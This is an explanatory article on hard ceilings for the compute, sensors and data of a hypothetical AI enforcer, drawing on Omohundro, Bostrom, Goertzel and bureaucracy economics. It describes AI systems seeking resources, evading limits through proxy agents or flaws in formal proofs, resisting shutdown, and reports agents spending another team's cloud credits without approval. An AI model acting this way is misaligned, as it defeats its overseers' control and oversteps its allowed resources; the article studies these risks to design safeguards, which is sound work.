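# Hard ceilings on the compute, sensors and data of AI enforcers

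## What is a resource ceiling on an AI enforcer, and why want one?

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or an institution run mainly by AI, with the power to detect and stop breaches of a short list of rules. Nobody has built one. Several writers have proposed it for a period in which AI far exceeds human ability and a small group, or one frightened government, could use it to do irreparable harm. A resource ceiling would be a limit, set by the law that founds the enforcer, on how much computing power it may use, what it may observe and what data it may hold. It is one way to keep the enforcer within its job. Few authors have proposed that exact arrangement, and much of the reasoning about it therefore comes from the regulation of computing power, constitutional law and the history of public budgets.

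Suppose the United States, China and the other major powers agree to build a single superintelligence, an AI well beyond people in nearly every field, and give this enforcer three tasks: stop countries from invading one another, stop anyone from releasing an engineered pandemic, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that could overpower it. Governments continue to handle ordinary murders, tax fraud and elections. This is a simplified version of the system in the online essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. In the essay's example, the AI warns a government that its planned invasion cannot succeed and, if the government goes ahead, destroys the weapons without injuring anyone.

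An AI enforcer that can do its job can also do many other things. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes an enforcer for space colonies, concedes that surveillance built to catch terrorists also catches political dissidents. Its case rests on the hope that engineers will one day build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit, and it says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees of that sort. A resource ceiling limits what the enforcer can do if those guarantees turn out weaker than expected.

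A resource ceiling is a kind of structural check: a limit on what an institution can do, rather than a rule about what it should want or decide. For example, a town can use a structural check by giving its police no tanks, instead of giving them tanks and forbidding their use. Most work on governing AI concerns rules. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can govern a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect if they state its obligations, permissions and prohibitions and then check whether it complied. The same paper shows that errors in rules can go unnoticed. When Wiles asked GPT-4, an older language model, to turn four English legal statements into code, three of the four results ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. A limit on the number of chips leaves less room for that kind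 of error, though it is much less precise than a rule.

### Compute, sensors and data

Compute is computing power, which engineers measure in chips, operations per second, or total operations (FLOP). It determines how much an enforcer can think and how many copies of itself it can run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) contrast compute with food in *How to Count AIs*. People need food to do anything, but extra meals do not make them think more, whereas an AI agent with extra compute can run more copies of itself, with more reasoning steps and more memory. Without compute, it stops. They conclude that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over its choices, whatever the agent wants.

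An enforcer with a fixed amount of compute can watch either many places lightly or a few places closely. Suppose one copy of the enforcer needs ten chips. Then 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, enough to assign one to each of 10,000 laboratories and data centres. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies with ten times the compute each.

Sensors such as satellites, cameras, air samplers and power meters on data centres determine what the enforcer can observe for itself. Limits on them would affect some of its three tasks more than others. Satellites can spot an army massing on a border but not someone growing a virus in a rented room, so an enforcer without instruments close to the ground would have to find that person some other way.

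The other way an enforcer gets information is usually data access, which sets what it can learn from records that other people hold, such as orders for synthetic DNA, sales of AI chips, bank transfers and hospital admissions. This information already exists, so the enforcer needs only permission to read it. An enforcer with few cameras and a right to read every company's files might well know more than one with a fleet of satellites. A ceiling on compute can be a single number, but a ceiling on sensors and data would often be a closed list of permitted sources, perhaps with a limit on how long the enforcer can keep what it collects.

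### What makes a ceiling hard

A hard ceiling is a maximum that the enforcer cannot decide on its own to exceed and that only a set procedure can change. One example is a ceiling of 100,000 chips written into the founding law. Several familiar arrangements look similar but limit the enforcer less.

A yearly budget might also pay for 100,000 chips, but it runs out after twelve months. Someone then has to set a new one, and could raise it to 120,000. A budget can still be used alongside a ceiling, changing from year to year as long as it stays below it. A reporting threshold of 100,000 chips would require the operator to notify an authority on passing that number. Other people would then know about the growth and might have time to react, but the operator could keep adding chips.

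An instruction to be frugal is weaker still, because it lets the enforcer judge how much to use. In *AGI 08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined giving a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. A sufficiently intelligent system, he argued, would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to do the computations that the revulsion prevented, or add a layer of software on top of itself and modify that. An enforcer told to use few chips could similarly keep its own count low and hand the work to machines that belong to somebody else. However, Omohundro was pessimistic about constraints in general and thought that trying to block every route was hopeless. His argument favours outside limits over inner instructions only if the system cannot quietly get around the outside limit.

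### Where demands for more would come from

A ceiling is needed only if an enforcer's resources would otherwise grow past it. The enforcer's mandate can drive that growth without any bad motive. Its job is to prevent certain events, and no quantity of chips or cameras reduces the chance of missing one to zero. After searching every registered laboratory for a dangerous virus, it can search the unregistered ones, then search the registered ones again. Each round turns up less than the last, but another always seems worthwhile as long as the enforcer gives up nothing by using more resources.

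Even a narrow mandate can require broad surveillance. Forethought's space proposal describes a nightwatchman that would act only against harms on a galactic scale and leave each colony to govern itself in every other respect. The proposal still expects fairly extensive surveillance, plausibly of every large industrial facility in a star system, along with audits of how the inhabitants use their compute. The same reasoning applies on Earth. Factories and data centres that can make forbidden things mostly make permitted ones, so an enforcer that has to rule out the forbidden ones must monitor every such facility. The job also grows as capacity does. If the stock of AI chips doubles, the number of places where someone could train a rival roughly doubles too.

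Resources would also be useful to the enforcer for almost any other goal it might have. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several drives, including one to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that is present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He reasoned that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

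In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. Money would help with most of a person's goals, but this does not show that the person will rob a bank, since people also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Wanting some money also does not imply wanting all of it. Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim is easy to grant, but he finds that the leading arguments do not establish the third.

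That is a serious objection to predictions of catastrophe, but the case for a ceiling needs only a fair chance that an enforcer would take or ask for more than its job requires, when the founders cannot tell from outside which requests are honest. How often AI systems behave like that is an empirical question, so *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis whose critics have raised the burden of proof without removing the concern. In tests reported in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), AI agents took shortcuts, such as spending another team's cloud credits without approval, in about one run in twenty, and considerably more often when the official route was blocked.

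Governments that fear their neighbours would also want the enforcer to watch more closely, and chip and satellite makers would want to sell it more of their products. Economists have a well-known theory of how public bodies grow when outside groups support them in this way.

### Niskanen's model

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, William Niskanen (1968) asked what a government bureau would do if its head wanted the largest possible budget. He thought this a reasonable proxy for most of what officials care about, since salary, reputation, power, patronage and ease of management all tend to rise with the budget. An AI enforcer draws no salary, but it could still want more resources because of its mandate and because resources are generally useful. Niskanen's theory also depends on how bureaus are funded. A bureau offers its sponsor, the body that funds it, a whole programme for a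 whole budget, which the sponsor must accept or reject as a package rather than buying by the unit as it would from a shop. Niskanen developed the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, and concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

Let *Q* be the amount of enforcement, measured in thousands of chips running for a year. The sponsor values it at *aQ* − *bQ*², so each additional unit adds less value than the last. Each unit costs *c*, with *c* smaller than *a*, for a total cost of *cQ*.

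The sponsor does best where the gap between benefit and cost is widest. That gap is (*a* − *c*)*Q* − *bQ*². Setting its slope, *a* − *c* − 2*bQ*, to zero gives

*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*.

The bureau alone knows what its work costs. It also knows that the sponsor will accept any package worth at least its price, because the alternative is no enforcement at all. It can therefore charge the full benefit, *aQ* − *bQ*², and it goes on enlarging the package for as long as the budget grows and still covers the cost. The budget covers the cost while *aQ* − *bQ*² is at least *cQ*, which means up to

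*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*,

exactly twice the best amount. One qualification applies. The budget itself stops growing at *Q* = *a*/2*b*, where another chip is worth nothing to the sponsor, and the bureau has no reason to go past that point. When *c* is at least *a*/2 the cost limit arrives first (or at the same moment) and the output is double. When *c* is lower, the bureau stops at *a*/2*b*, which is too much but less than double, and it collects more money than it needs.

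Suppose *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 60, with money in millions of dollars. The best amount is then 40/2 = 20, or 20,000 chips, but the bureau gets 40,000.

| Thousands of chips | Benefit to sponsor | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 (best for the sponsor) | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 (the bureau's choice) | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

At 40,000 chips, every dollar goes on real enforcement, so an auditor would find no waste, but the sponsor is no better off than with no enforcer. If chips became cheaper and *c* fell to 30, the best amount would be 35,000 chips, but the bureau would stop at 50,000. Its budget would then be 2,500 and its costs 1,500.

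Suppliers gain from the oversized bureau too. In Niskanen's numerical example, where unit costs rise with output, a bureau produces about two-thirds more than a competitive industry would, and the surplus that goes to the owners of specialised inputs rises from 1,250 to about 3,470. He expected those owners to join the bureau in promoting demand for its services. For an AI enforcer, these owners would include chip makers and data centre builders.

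Suppose the founding law sets a ceiling of 20,000 chips, which stops overgrowth. The ceiling does not have to match the best point very accurately, because three-quarters of the maximum surplus remains at 10,000 or 30,000 chips. But this assumes a smooth benefit curve, and security may not follow one, since an enforcer slightly too weak to stop a rival might be worth very little.

The ceiling doesn't stop the bureau from overcharging, since it can still demand 1,600 for 20,000 chips that cost 1,200. Niskanen later came to think that bureaus seek this gap between budget and cost, according to *Niskanen: Bureaucrats and Politicians*, a set of reading notes on his revised theory. An enforcer could spend the extra 400 on more sensors or data, which is a reason to put ceilings on those as well.

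Without a ceiling, the enforcer and its sponsor argue over the budget every year. A ceiling settles the yearly argument about size, so they would bargain over raising the ceiling instead. Raising it from 20,000 to 40,000 chips would increase the largest budget the enforcer could obtain from 1,600 to 2,400 in every later year. The enforcer would still have the advantage of knowing more than its sponsor about both threats and costs. But the founders can make this negotiation rare and public, and can require the consent of people who have no stake in the yearly budget.

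### The power of sponsors

The weak point in this theory is the sponsor, who reveals the most it would pay for every quantity and then accepts whatever package the bureau offers. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), Miller and Moe called this odd because a legislature that did so would not be serving its own interests, and because in real budgeting the legislature makes the final decision. They kept Niskanen's assumption that the bureau wants as large a budget as possible and changed only the bargaining, so that the sponsor pays a flat price per unit and chooses the quantity.

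The result is very different if the sponsor hides how much it wants and asks the bureau how much it would supply at each price. The bureau gets its largest budget by promising as much as each price will cover, which reveals its true costs. In the example, the sponsor learns that a chip costs 60 and buys 20,000, the best amount. If the sponsor instead reveals its demand and lets the bureau name the price, revenue would be highest at a price of 50, but that is below cost, so the bureau has to charge 60 and again sells 20,000. If chips cost only 30, the bureau would charge 50 and sell 25,000 when 35,000 would be best, so the enforcer would end up too small.

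The doubling comes from the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare made the same point in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, arguing that Niskanen's result holds only for a bureau that can charge its sponsor the most the sponsor would pay for each successive unit. The oversized bureau has not held up as a general law of government. Political scientists, including McCubbins and Schwartz in 1984 and Kiewiet and McCubbins in 1991, also argued that the American Congress does control its agencies.

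According to what survives of the theory, a sponsor loses when only the bureau knows its costs, when everyone can see how badly the sponsor wants the service, and when the sponsor can neither go without it nor buy it elsewhere. None of these economists was writing about AI, but an AI enforcer would fit this description better than most agencies do. Human auditors would struggle to check a superintelligence's statement that it needs another 10,000 chips. Governments could hardly hide how much they want to avoid a pandemic. If they went without the enforcer, they would again face the dangers that led them to build it. They could not turn to a competitor either, because one of the enforcer's tasks is to prevent any comparable system from existing.

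*The sponsor strikes back*, a study of how sponsors deal with budget-maximizing bureaus, finds that a sponsor can keep more of the surplus by understating its demand, and can do so without deception by publicly binding itself to buy less. A ceiling in an enforcer's founding law is a commitment of that kind, and it raises three questions. Does limiting the enforcer's chips, sensors and records actually limit its power? Who can lift the ceiling, and how much of their information comes from the enforcer? What happens when a rival outgrows the enforcer, and the limit that kept it safe leaves it too weak to do its job?

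## Who has proposed limiting an enforcer's resources, and who would let them grow?

People who have designed AI enforcers have mostly limited the enforcer's intelligence or remit, and have written little about how many chips it may use. The clearest proposals to limit hardware and data come from people writing about advanced AI in general. Some of them want an AI weak enough for people to manage. Others would let it become as strong as its job requires, and rely on having built it correctly.

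### Limits written into the enforcer's goals

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a system that would hold dangerous technology in check while people work out how to build far more powerful AI safely. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. Goertzel wanted to connect it to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world. It would also control a very large force of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its mandate went well beyond keeping the peace and included helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

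The limits on the Nanny are goals that its programmers give it. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals and from rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary.

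Goertzel kept the intelligence modest because he thought nobody knew how to build a system that keeps its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent. He thought building a mildly superhuman system would be very difficult, but still an engineering problem. The limit on intelligence is therefore meant to make the goals easier to trust.

An inhibition against rapid change is a loose ceiling because it permits slow change. Growth of 2 per cent a year, which few people would call rapid, comes to more than a fiftyfold increase over 200 years. Goertzel also wrote that the Nanny would not modify itself radically, which might rule this out, but the Nanny would decide what counts as radical. Nothing on his list limits its chips, cameras or robots, so it could keep its intelligence constant and still run a thousand times as many copies of itself.

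Omohundro argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources. Goertzel replied that this argument was mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing for survival with others of similar power, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. But the argument doesn't depend on such rivals. In slides from 2011, Omohundro applied it to a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It applies equally to the Nanny, since more robots would help it cure diseases.

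Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a broader objection, summarised in the wiki entry *Nanny AI*. They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a Friendly AI, researchers' term at the time for a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Whether they are right depends on which problem is hardest. If it is keeping goals stable through repeated self-modification, a Nanny that barely modifies itself largely avoids it, but if it is stating the goals correctly in the first place, limiting the Nanny's intelligence helps much less. Goertzel conceded that the problem of stating goals has no perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals, but admitted that it might misread that instruction too.

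In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), Goertzel considered a later and still looser version, a Nanny that would either delay the Singularity (the arrival of AI vastly beyond human ability) or prevent it forever. A permanent Nanny would have no successor to hand over to, so it would also lose the 200-year limit.

### Limits proved from outside

Omohundro's 2011 slides also list properties he wanted engineers to prove about an AI system. The program would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve itself only in specified ways. A fifth property extends the other four to any computation the program starts, which covers the proxy agents he had warned about in 2009.

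For an enforcer, this list would come much closer to a hard ceiling than anything in Goertzel's design. The founding law could name the data centres where the enforcer may run, and the builders would have to prove that it cannot run anywhere else. Omohundro thought such constraints would do much to counter the drives he worried about, because the system could not gain more resources however strong those drives were.

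Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, explained what the proofs would involve. Engineers first write a formal model of the hardware and programming environment. They state the limit in the language of that model, for instance that the program never sends instructions to a processor outside a given list. Then they prove that the program stays within the limit whenever it runs. A proof checker, a program short enough for people to inspect directly, confirms that each step follows.

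A proof about a machine describes a model of it, and the real machine may differ. Omohundro gave the example of virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical computer and are supposed to be isolated from each other. Researchers had shown that one virtual machine could recover another's secret decryption key from traces in the shared processor's instruction cache. A system trying to exceed its limits would have good reason to search for gaps like this. Omohundro also cited Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, who described how to rig a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The rigged compiler plants a back door in Unix and copies the trick into later versions of itself, and nobody reading the source code of either would find it.

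Omohundro therefore wanted the system to have goals that favour obeying the limits, as well as an external proof that it will. Without such goals, a capable system would look for mistakes in the model the proof relies on. If there were no proof, the limits would be defined only in the system's own terms, and it might interpret a specified resource differently from its makers.

As a general fallback, Omohundro suggested having the system shut itself down if any reading from its environment leaves a narrow range. That suits a laboratory system better than an enforcer, because an attacker could switch off the enforcer by pushing one reading out of range. Omohundro was writing about early systems in severely restricted surroundings. He thought that constraining systems out in the world would be hard and would probably require help from AI.

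Omohundro's slides include a plan for getting that help. A first, limited system helps people design better hardware for a second system, as well as a "global immune system", which sounds much like an enforcer. The second system has looser constraints but stronger proofs, and it helps design a third. So he expected the limits to loosen as engineers learned to prove more. A hard ceiling would also require someone other than the AI to approve each step.

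Some computer scientists doubt that mathematics can provide this much assurance. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They built on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. For any program *T*, one can write a second program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so a perfect harm detector could be used to decide whether any program halts, which would contradict Turing's result.

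This is a problem for a filter that checks each of an enforcer's plans and blocks only the harmful ones, but it matters less for limits on resources. Omohundro's engineers would be writing one program along with a proof about it, so they would not need to judge every possible program. The theorem also concerns machines that can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. An enforcer with a fixed memory and a fixed allowance of, say, 10²⁵ operations cannot do that. It must stop by the end of its allowance, and anyone with the same amount of compute and the same inputs could predict what it will do by running a copy.

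Nobody could do that in practice for an enforcer that takes in data from the whole world. Alfonseca and colleagues say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and poverty, which require powerful sensors and a lot of information. An enforcer would need those too. Formal verification is therefore more promising for showing that an enforcer stays on its own chips than that it uses them well.

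### Keeping the machine weak

Bostrom gave the best-known account of such limits in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided ways of controlling an AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. One way to limit an AI, which he called stunting, is to run it on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict its data. Another, boxing, restricts its contact with the world, for example by putting it inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves or letting it communicate only by typing yes or no. Capping an enforcer's compute would be a form of stunting, capping its sensors would be a form of boxing, and capping its data would have elements of both.

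An enforcer has to watch the world and intervene in it, so it cannot be sealed off from it. Stunting, which means limiting an AI's hardware or data, looks more practical, but Bostrom saw a dilemma in it. According to John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI with too little hardware or data is just another dumb piece of software, while one with slightly too much can overcome its handicaps. Bostrom was also doubtful about restricting data. Even an AI allowed to study only the chemistry of peptides (short chains of amino acids) might infer a great deal about other subjects from that data or by pure reasoning.

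In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on the book, one participant proposed separate limits for each skill, including a ban on learning programming languages so that the AI could not rewrite itself. Another replied that an AI with no access to its own code could still build a stronger intelligence inside its memory, as data. Separate ceilings on compute, sensors and records have the advantage that an auditor can count chips and cameras more easily than skills.

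Bostrom also considered giving the AI a goal that it can almost completely fulfil. Its makers would generate secret strings of numbers, lock them away, and build an AI whose only goal is to receive them as rewards. The first string would fulfil 99 per cent of that goal, and the second would fulfil 99 per cent of what remained. After two rewards, only 0.01 per cent would be left, so the AI would have little reason to risk a plan to seize the rest. In Bostrom's example, the AI always cooperates if defecting carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next reward and cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk.

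An enforcer built this way would have little reason to push against its ceiling, unlike one that can always search the laboratories again. But Bostrom doubted that the scheme was safe, because the AI might take dangerous precautions in case the people handing out its rewards became incapacitated, made a mistake or lost power to a new regime. An enforcer would have good reason to worry about this, since governments do fall.

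According to *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, Bostrom regarded limits on capability as a short-term measure, because at some point people will want to select an AI's motivations. *Superintelligence 13* adds the practical reason that limits stall a superintelligence without making it safe to use at full strength, and somebody less careful may then overtake it with an AI that has no limits. An enforcer's position is somewhat different because part of its job is to stop the less careful developer. The notes also suggest that a limited AI could be useful enough to help the world reach a more stable situation, which is close to the reason for wanting an enforcer.

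### Enforcers that are meant to grow

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay that an AI alignment researcher wrote after a week's visit to Forethought, argues that the enforcer should keep improving itself. The enforcer would prevent or audit any system that could rival it, so its own ability limits how capable other systems can become. Suppose it can safely supervise AI up to half as capable as itself. If it stays at 100 units forever, the rest of the world stays at 50, and countries that want powerful AI have a reason to reject the arrangement. If it grows to 1,000, the others can go to 500.

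The powers that build the enforcer might at first give it the forces and resources it needs. Later it might earn the means to improve itself by taking part ethically in the world economy, although the author is undecided about this. Surveillance should intrude as little as possible, but the essay does not list permitted sensors. The enforcer would prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the founders agreed in advance. The major powers would have to agree by consensus to amend its duties or retire it.

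An enforcer that earned its own money would not need the kind of sponsor that Niskanen's bureaus depend on. It could keep growing after every government had stopped funding it. It would also compete with AI systems for customers while deciding which of them may operate. Governments could instead fund the same growth with grants, which they could withhold.

The essay's plan assumes that engineers have basically worked out how to build AI that people can trust. It offers several weaker versions for a less favourable world. If countries will not hand over enough resources for the enforcer to stop an invasion by force, the enforcer could try to prevent wars through diplomacy. If the United States and China cannot trust one shared system, each could build its own, with the Chinese enforcer overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everybody else. The founders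 could also divide the work among three AIs, which would limit each one but not their combined resources. One would decide on an action, another would check that it is within the remit, and a third would carry it out.

Forethought would give the nightwatchman in each inhabited star system a decisive strategic advantage over the colony it watches, meaning that nobody there could successfully oppose it. To keep that advantage, the nightwatchman might have to ensure that any new superintelligence is either aligned with it or unable to interfere. This in effect sets a minimum for its resources, which rises as the colony grows, but no maximum. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes.

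Instead of limits on strength, the authors ask for 100 per cent reliability, which they hope to approach with backups, error correction and software formally proved correct. They set the standard so high because there would be so many colonies. If each of a million nightwatchmen had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 63 per cent, and the authors fear that a single rogue star system might be able to destroy everything around it. If all the nightwatchmen had the same design, one bug would affect every colony. Different designs would avoid that but make it more likely that one of them is flawed, so the authors see an unavoidable trade-off.

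They would allow legitimate authorities to update the rules. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, for example, every nightwatchman would start to enforce it, so voters could widen even a precisely specified remit. Surveillance would vary with the danger. Checks on taxpayers could be fairly lax, while checks for anyone trying to destroy the universe would be extremely thorough.

The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off, but only after people had settled every reachable star system and, ideally, after the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would not help anyone living under a faulty nightwatchman before then.

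### AI that owns nothing

Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, proposes six rules for AI legislation, three of which limit an AI's control over resources. An AI may not commit a user's resources without the user's authorisation. It may not own money, property, patents or shares. It may not hold public or corporate office, because officials direct their organisations' resources. Tao treats every decision as a commitment of resources, so a person who can withhold the resources can stop the decision.

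These rules cover AI in general, from driverless taxis to superintelligence. The ban on holding office would probably rule out an AI enforcer with its own authority, though human officials could still run one as a tool. The rules specify who must approve the resources but set no maximum. For routine uses, Tao expects people to give approval in advance, just as someone who orders a driverless taxi agrees to let it use the car's battery. A group of governments could likewise approve a hundred million chips in a single vote. Tao takes seriously the possibility that an AI will talk people into approving too much, and recommends educating users and designing better procedures for dealing with AI.

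Tao wants emergency switches that software cannot reach. An AI can operate a physical device only if someone has connected the device's controls to a computer, so a manual switch on the power supply stays under human control until somebody replaces it. Brian Clegg made a simpler version of this argument in a review of Bostrom's book, suggesting that people could shut down the power station that supplies the AI. A manual switch works better for an AI in one building than for an enforcer with robots, which could replace the switch themselves. Tao proposes building safeguards into the robots too, but the switch is then only as dependable as the robots' software.

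### Weakness or reliability?

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves open | How the limit would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Speed of self-improvement; 200 years in control | Chips, surveillance, robots | Goals inside the AI |
| Omohundro's limited systems | Hardware, resources, self-improvement | The amounts, and when to relax them | Mathematical proof, plus goals that favour obedience |
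| Bostrom's stunting and boxing | Speed, memory, data, contact with the world | The right level | Physical and informational barriers |
| *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* | Duties | Growth, earnings, sensors | Alignment and a treaty |
| Forethought's nightwatchmen | Remit; possibly a distant switch-off | Whatever a decisive advantage requires | Provably secure software |
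| Tao's rules for AI | Ownership, office, unapproved spending | How much people may approve | Law, authorisation built into the AI, manual switches |

None of these works contains a full constitutional design for an enforcer's resources, with a figure for its compute, a list of its sensors and rules for its data. They differ on whether people's confidence in a powerful AI in charge should come from being able to defeat it if it went wrong or from expecting that it will not go wrong.

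If strength is a single quantity, any enforcer that can beat a rival too strong for people is also too strong for people. Let *R* be the strength of the strongest rival the enforcer must stop, and *K* the greatest strength that people could still overpower. Safety through weakness requires a ceiling above *R* and below *K*, which is possible only if *K* is greater than *R*. In that case, people could overpower the rival themselves and would need the enforcer only to find it or to act faster.

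People's ability to control an AI depends on more than how strong it is. People would know where the enforcer's chips are and could control its electricity, but they might not know that a secret rival existed. An enforcer with 100,000 chips in three known buildings could be easier to stop than a hidden system with 20,000. The location and ownership of the chips may therefore matter as much as the number, which supports Omohundro's specified hardware and Tao's ban on AI property, and counts against letting an enforcer buy data centres with its own earnings.

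Those who would rely on an enforcer's reliability have to establish it before they hand over power, and a ceiling is worth more the less sure they are of it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the enforcer is faulty in a way that would cause irreparable harm, and that a ceiling would prevent half of that harm. The ceiling then removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worth having only if it raises the chance of missing an equally terrible threat by less than that. Much of the disagreement between these writers is about how likely a fault is. If the chance were one in a thousand, which is nearer to what Forethought hopes for, the same ceiling would remove only a twentieth of a point, and even a small loss of enforcement would outweigh it.

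## How could a compute ceiling be measured and enforced?

A ceiling on compute needs a unit that people outside the enforcer can count. The founding law could cap the number of chips, their speed, the operations they perform, how many work together or the electricity they draw.

| What the law caps | What that limits | How an outsider counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The size of the fleet | Read serial numbers on site and compare them with the makers' sales records |
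| Operations per second | How much the enforcer can think at one moment | Multiply the number of chips by their rated speed |
| Operations per training run | The size of any new model it trains | Inspect the code and logs, or rerun part of the job |
| Operations per year | All its thinking over the year | Meter each chip, or estimate from chips and power |
| Size of a connected cluster | How many chips can work closely on one job | Trace the cables and measure the traffic |
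| Electric power | Everything on the site, roughly | Read a meter on the supply line |

The number of chips is the easiest of these to explain, but chips differ greatly in speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that measures compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To convert another chip, an inspector multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, then divides by the H100's result, 990 × 16 = 15,840. NVIDIA rates its newer Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives 64,000 or 140,000 before dividing. One Rubin therefore counts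 as about four H100s or nearly nine, depending on the format. If the law set the limit at 100,000 chips of any kind, an enforcer could replace its H100s with Rubins and have up to nearly nine times as much compute.

A cap on operations per second closes that gap but ignores memory and the links between chips, which often determine how fast a model runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* but still prefer to count operations, because measures of memory speed are too complicated and variable for a clear legal trigger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *AI chips* data collection that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. On that trend, a fleet held to the same number of operations per second could do about 1.8 times as much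 agent work after a year of replacing its chips.

A yearly total would allow bursts. An enforcer with twice the chips it needs could use a year's allowance in six months, or save most of it for an emergency. That might help it deal with crises, but seizing power would also require a short period of great strength. A cap on operations per second prevents such bursts. *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's chapter in *Keep the Future Human*, combines both kinds of limit for AI in general, with 10²⁷ operations in total for anything an AI produces and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. About 5,700 Rubin chips running at their peak 8-bit speed would reach the per-second limit.

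Electric power is the easiest quantity to measure without entering a data centre. NVIDIA fits about 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, so 100,000 chips need about 250 megawatts. Converting power into compute is imprecise if nobody knows which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the company reported using 1.9 gigawatts. The 90 per cent range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion relies on NVIDIA's yearly sales mix, the power each type of chip needs and an uncertain allowance for other equipment. An inspector who knew which chips were installed could make a much more precise estimate. A power cap alone would also become less restrictive with each new generation of hardware. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times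 as much model output per megawatt from Rubin systems as from their predecessors.

### From chips to copies

Suppose the founding law allows 100,000 Rubin chips. Each has a peak speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the enforcer gets only a fraction of that speed, called the utilisation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5 to 30 per cent for running models. At 20 per cent, the yearly total is

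100,000 × (1.75 × 10¹⁶) × 0.2 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

At 5 per cent it would be 2.8 × 10²⁷, and at 30 per cent 1.7 × 10²⁸. Better engineering could therefore let the enforcer do six times as much work with the same chips, before anyone improved the model.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its active parameters are the numbers in the model that take part in the calculation. Epoch AI counts two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The fleet performs 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so it can process 1.75 billion tokens per second.

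Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8.3 tokens per second. At that rate, the fleet could run 210 million copies at once, continuously at human speed. But AI models often use more tokens than people for the same job. On a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that would take a person an hour. At those rates, the fleet could do the work of between 6 and 63 million people at any moment.

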